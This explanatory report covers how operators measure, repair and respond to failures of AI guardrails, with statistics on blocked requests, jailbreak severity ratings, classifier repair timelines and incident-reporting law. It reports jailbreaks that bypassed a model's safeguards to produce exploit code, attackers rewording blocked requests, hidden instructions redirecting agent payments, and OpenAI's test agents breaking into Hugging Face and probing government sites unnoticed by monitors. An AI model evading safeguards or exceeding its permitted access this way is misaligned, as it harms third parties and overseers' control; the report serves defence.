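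The method has this name because its estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the release probabilities are right. With random release, the operator sets the probabilities, so poor predictions don't bias the result. This is the same correction as prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 1, applied to blocked requests.

### What a fixed threshold still reveals

Most guardrails use a fixed threshold and release no blocked requests at random, so the probability *p* is zero for every request that scores 0.80 or higher. The weighted count would then require dividing by zero, and the doubly robust estimate would lose its correction, leaving only the judge's predictions.

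*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) shows that such records still contain some information near the threshold. The guardrail allows a request that scores 0.799 and blocks one that scores 0.801, although the two are almost the same. The method takes a small neighbourhood around each case and calculates how often the system would have made each decision there. At the threshold, it would have made each decision about half the time, so the nearby cases can stand in for an experiment.

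This works if the outcome changes smoothly with the score. If 2% of the allowed requests scoring between 0.78 and 0.80 prove harmful, we can reasonably expect about 2% of those just above 0.80 to be harmful too, and use that figure when considering a threshold of 0.81.

Extending the estimate to 0.90 requires a much stronger assumption, that the effect of allowing a request is the same at every score. For 4,000 requests, 2% would mean 80 harmful ones, while the random release pointed to 120. An underestimate is expected because the score is meant to rise with the chance of harm. Narita and colleagues note that if the assumption fails, their method still estimates the effect at the boundary, so it may still work for small policy changes.

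They applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers received a coupon. The method predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. Mercari's customers had little reason to manipulate which side of the rule they fell on, but attackers have reason to adjust a request until it just passes. If they do, the traffic immediately below 0.80 will contain unusually many attacks and will no longer resemble the traffic immediately above it.

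### Human judgements of the decision not taken

Reviewers can also read a blocked request and judge whether allowing it would have caused harm. This takes less effort than a release, but their judgements may be systematically wrong, for example if they assume that anything the guardrail blocked must be suspicious.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of adding such judgements to the doubly robust estimator. The method comes from medicine, where a hospital might ask doctors how patients would have responded to a different dose of potassium. Using the doctors' answers only to improve the predictions *m* keeps the estimate unbiased even if the answers are biased, whereas treating them as real outcomes carries their bias into the estimate.

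In the spam example, suppose reviewers judge 300 more blocked requests and call 5% of them harmful, when the true share is 3%. Pooling those 15 with the 6 harmful requests found among the 200 released gives 21 out of 500, which raises the estimated total from 120 harmful requests to 168. With 3,000 judgements the estimate would be 195, so more judgements make it worse. If the operator instead uses the judgements to train the judge, the 200 released requests still correct the total.

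This protection requires common support. In a category where the operator releases nothing, human judgements are the only evidence, and there are no observed outcomes to correct them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. It handles two groups separately, using ordinary accuracy measures for patients with a clear outcome and expert guesses for the rest. An operator could do the same for severe categories, so that nobody mistakes the reviewers' opinion for a measured rate.

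Even where the judgements can't bias the result, they can make it less precise. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (October 2026), Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues study which judgements are worth buying when experts are expensive and language models are cheap but make systematic errors. Their method chooses how many judgements to buy from each source for each kind of case. Compared with using no judgements, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% in a simulated clinical problem and by 10.77% in an educational one with judgements from a language model.

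Their formulas show how quickly a judge becomes useless when harm is rare. Suppose the guardrail blocks 200 requests of one kind, 3% of such requests are harmful, and the operator releases 10. A yes-or-no judge can assess the other 190. The table shows what happens to the mean squared error of the predicted harmful share, which determines how much the predictions help:

| Share the judge calls harmful (the true share is 3%) | Effect of a few judgements | Effect of all 190 |
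|---|---|---|
| 4% | Error falls | Error falls by 90% |
| 8% | Error rises at first, and is back at its starting level after about 38 | Error falls by 10% |
| 10% | Error rises | Error rises by 67% |

Even a judge that is off by five percentage points is hardly worth using here, so the operator needs a pilot study to measure each judge's bias before spending the budget. The estimated gains depend on that pilot being accurate.

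### Blocked attackers try again

All of these estimates treat the traffic as fixed, meaning that the outcome in one case does not depend on the decisions made in others. D'Amour lists this among the assumptions behind the bounds. Attackers violate it because what they send next depends on what the guardrail has just blocked.

Suppose 100 attackers a day each send one request that the current guardrail allows. In replay, a stricter guardrail blocks 90 of them, so the operator expects 10 successful attacks a day. After release, each blocked attacker rewords the request and tries again, up to five attempts in all. If every attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, about 41 of the 100 attackers succeed, and the guardrail receives about 410 attack requests instead of 100. Attackers who learn from each refusal would succeed more often.

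Retries distort the estimate for a looser guardrail in the opposite direction. If 4,000 spam blocks came from people who each tried twice before giving up, only 2,000 people were blocked. Raising the threshold would then produce about 2,000 additional answers, because nobody would need to ask again.

Repeated attempts also make random release riskier than it looks. An attacker who sends ten versions of a blocked request, each with a 5% chance of release, has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat describes the same problem with fraudsters who try a card ten times in a row. His solution is to decide once for each payment session, allowing every attempt in it or none.

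For a guardrail, it often makes sense to randomize by account. The operator assigns a random 5% of accounts to the new threshold and leaves them there for several weeks. The comparison then includes retries, complaints and changes in what people ask for, which tests on single requests miss. However, randomizing by account gives fewer independent observations. If the 6 harmful requests came from two accounts, three from each, the interval for the daily total would be about 15 to 430 instead of 44 to 261.

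Randomising by account fails against someone who controls many accounts. An attacker with 100 accounts is almost certain (99.4%) to have at least one in the lenient group, and can send everything through it once they notice the difference. The operator should assign accounts that share payment details or other links to the same group, and leave out accounts already under investigation.

A staged release limits the damage if a change goes wrong by applying the new guardrail to perhaps 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. It is most informative about ordinary users, because those in the first group are a reasonable guide to the rest. It can exaggerate the benefit of a stricter guardrail, because attackers may move to accounts that still have the old one. Attacks in the protected group would then fall even if the new guardrail were easy to evade. Attackers would have no reason to learn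 how to evade it until it covered every account, so the operator should compare the miss rate in the weeks after full release with the prediction.

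## Acting on an alarm: response times, responsibilities and legal duties

Repairing and testing a guardrail can take days or weeks, and attacks continue in the meantime. The operator can limit the harm with quicker measures, but most of these also inconvenience legitimate users. The operator should decide in advance who will judge which measure the evidence supports, because that judgment is often needed at night or at a weekend.

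### Six responses, from mild to severe

The table gives one reasonable division of responsibility, not an established standard.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review of similar traffic | An alarm, even if nobody can explain it yet | The analyst on duty |
| Stricter threshold for one category of harm | Several confirmed attacks in that category that got through | The engineer on call for the guardrail |
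| Extra verification, such as proof of identity | Attacks concentrated in one kind of account, without proof against individual users | The heads of the safety and product teams |
| Account suspension | Confirmed harmful requests from the account, and a check that nobody has stolen its access key | A trained investigator, with a second opinion for large customers |
| Withdrawal of a tool | A confirmed attack that did serious harm through the tool, and no rule ready that would stop it | A senior incident lead who can be reached at any hour |
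| Rollback to an earlier guardrail or model | Errors that began with a release and disappear when the old version handles the same requests | The person responsible for the release |

The people on call should be able to take the first two steps without asking anyone. A stricter threshold should expire after a day or so unless someone renews it, so that it doesn't stay in place through neglect.

The team can take the steps on the list out of order. If hidden instructions have made an agent send payments to a stranger, the first step is to withdraw the agent's access to the payment tool.

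### Why slow detection often costs more than slow repair

Suppose attacks succeed at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The team needs *D* hours to detect them and another *R* hours to repair the guardrail. The number of successful attacks is:

*N* = *r*(*D* + *R*)

Here *D* is the time from the first successful attack to a confirmed finding, including the statistical delay of the alarm and the time reviewers need. With 5 successful attacks an hour, 48 hours to detect and 20 to repair, the total is 5 × (48 + 20) = 340 successful attacks.

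| Change | Successful attacks | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 0 |
| Repair takes 10 hours instead of 20 | 290 | 50 |
| Detection takes 24 hours instead of 48 | 220 | 120 |
| Both | 170 | 170 |

An hour saved at either stage prevents five attacks. Halving the detection time prevents more attacks than halving the repair time only because detection takes longer. A team that could save either ten hours of repair or five hours of detection for the same money would therefore prevent more attacks by shortening the repair. Twenty hours is a plausible repair time, since a round of Sangfor's automated retraining took about 16 hours.

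Speed matters more if the attack is spreading. If the rate starts at 5 an hour and doubles every day, about 1,060 attacks succeed in the same 68 hours. Halving the repair time prevents about 310 of them, and halving the detection time prevents about 620, because the hours saved are at the end, when the rate is highest.

A security breach at Anthropic shows that detection can take much longer than repair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip reached Anthropic in April 2026. The company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. Halving the detection time would have shortened the breach by more than a week,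 compared with at most 45 minutes from halving the repair time.

### When a temporary measure is worth its cost

A temporary measure can prevent attacks while the repair is under way. Suppose that, two hours after detection, the on-call engineer sets a stricter threshold that stops 60% of the attacks in the example. Over the remaining 18 hours, 36 attacks succeed instead of 90. The stricter threshold therefore prevents 54 attacks, slightly more than halving the repair time would. If it also wrongly blocks 40 more requests an hour, that adds up to 720 wrongful blocks, or about 13 for each attack prevented.

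The engineer may have to decide before knowing whether the alarm is real. Suppose the team considers one successful attack as bad as 50 wrongful blocks. The stricter threshold causes 40 wrongful blocks an hour whether or not the alarm is real. If the alarm is real, the threshold also prevents three attacks an hour, which is as good as avoiding 150 wrongful blocks. Using it is therefore better than doing nothing if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 40/150, or about 27%.

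Withdrawing the tool that the attackers use would stop all five attacks an hour, which together are as bad as 250 wrongful blocks. If it also interrupted 200 legitimate tasks an hour, each as bad as a wrongful block, the team would need to be more than 80% sure that the attack was real before withdrawal was better than doing nothing. Even then, the stricter threshold would be the better choice. But if each attack were as bad as 500 wrongful blocks, much weaker evidence would justify withdrawing the tool. It would be better than doing nothing if the chance of a real attack were above 8%, and better than the stricter threshold if it were above 16%.

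### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different attack tasks it works for
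- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated informational regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Staff can raise it, for example if no repair is possible soon, but they can't lower it. The rating also depends on the date. In December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious. Today any scanner finds that flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

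The scale followed a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

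On Anthropic's scale, such a jailbreak would probably rate low. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and has an interest in low ratings for its own models. The scale will be more useful if outsiders score the same jailbreaks and give them similar ratings. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The case also shows that the mildest response available to an operator depends on the controls it has already built. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. An operator that may need to restrict one region, customer group or tool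 should test its ability to do so before an emergency.

### Anthropic's arrangement of May 2025

The best-documented process for finding and fixing jailbreaks is the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic combined real-time classifiers with three ways to detect jailbreaks that got past them: offline monitoring, a bug bounty, and outside companies that watched public forums and black markets. It said it would rank each jailbreak by severity and aim to reinforce the classifiers "within days to weeks".

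According to the accompanying safeguards report, Anthropic expected to adjust its classifiers in one to ten days in many cases, while attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness might need new defences that took weeks or months. Training a new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours. Putting it into production could add days, however, so faster training would hardly shorten the total repair time.

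The company tested this kind of repair on about 16,000 red-team prompts, split by date. After it trained the guardrail on generated variations of the earlier half, the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic considered a delay of days acceptable because it expected someone building a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that worked across the whole subject would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. One day in ten is about 36 days a year, which leaves room for three jailbreaks that last ten days each or 36 that last one day each. The reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that can do irreversible harm with a single payment or deletion.

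The report also says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if a change materially weakens the case that the safeguards are sufficient. The company can also switch the classifiers back on for an exempted customer if it finds signs of misuse.

### What has changed since

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes several changes:

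| Part of the arrangement | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline monitoring | Finds jailbreaks in use and estimates how common they are | De-emphasised, because the results were not actionable enough |
| Bug bounty | Pays $1,500 to $26,000 | Pays up to $45,000, with over 100 active participants a month |
| Repair | Days to weeks | Slower than the company had hoped for jailbreaks found privately |
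| Exemptions from the classifiers | For a whole organisation | For named individuals in large organisations |

Anthropic knew of no public jailbreak since May 2025 that worked across the whole subject, which fits its prediction. But it gave no repair times for the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers found, so outsiders can't tell by how much it missed its target. One repair was still under way.

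Giving less weight to offline monitoring makes it easier to miss attackers who keep their jailbreaks secret, because they can be found only in the traffic. Bounties and forum searches find only jailbreaks that someone reports or publishes. The decision may have applied only to chemical and biological weapons, since Anthropic's July description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists offline monitoring as one of the layers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports that the company extended offline monitoring to most of its staff's use of advanced agents.

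The Next Web described a second failure that went unnoticed for far longer than the stolen key. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so no alarm based on the logs could have gone off. A later review by another Claude model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that came from neither source, plus a random 30 of the red-team conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

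A simple check could have revealed this. Anthropic was already sending identical test prompts through its own service, Amazon's and Google's to confirm that all three blocked the same content, but it had not considered the contractor platforms a risk. An operator should list every route by which anyone, including staff and suppliers, can reach the model, and regularly test each route with a prompt that the guardrail must block.

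Developers may become able to find weaknesses in guardrails faster before release. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reports that an automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human bounty submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic has not yet published the details, and attackers could build similar systems. The company also aims to have a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

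Outside testers remain valuable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

### From event to notification at OpenAI

OpenAI's report on an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, gives dates for each stage of the response. The intrusion involved OpenAI's own agents during an internal test, not users attacking a guardrail, so the dates don't show how fast the company detects jailbreaks.

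| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the compromise to find the link, but it informed Hugging Face the day it did. One earlier alarm came on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to a test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. Faster detection helps only if the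 person who receives the alarm has the information and authority to act on it.

In September 2026, the Associated Press reported another case involving OpenAI's own agents, which had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI had disclosed the probing by September 25.

Both companies in the July intrusion changed how they handle alarms. OpenAI's plan includes a centralised incident response process and better alerting. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also says that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

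### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

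These duties don't yet apply to most systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Since August 2, 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

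### State laws in the United States

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

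| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | Without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | The model's developer | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
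| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |

Most guardrail failures will not meet these definitions. California's definition covers events such as injuries from stolen model weights, or harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak that produced 340 spam messages would not count. Many operators are more likely to face an older duty under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which normally requires the company responsible for the data to notify the authorities within 72 hours if an agent leaks customers' personal data.

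These deadlines can expire before the repair is finished. If a two-day deadline started when the attack was detected, a 20-hour repair would leave 28 hours, but a repair that took a week would miss it. The operator should therefore involve a lawyer when reviewers confirm serious harm, and record when staff first became aware of it.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must inform the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Before retraining or rolling back, the operator should save the guardrail, its threshold, the model version and the relevant logs. A team that deletes logs after 30 days should suspend that deletion for the affected traffic, as far as privacy law and its contracts allow.
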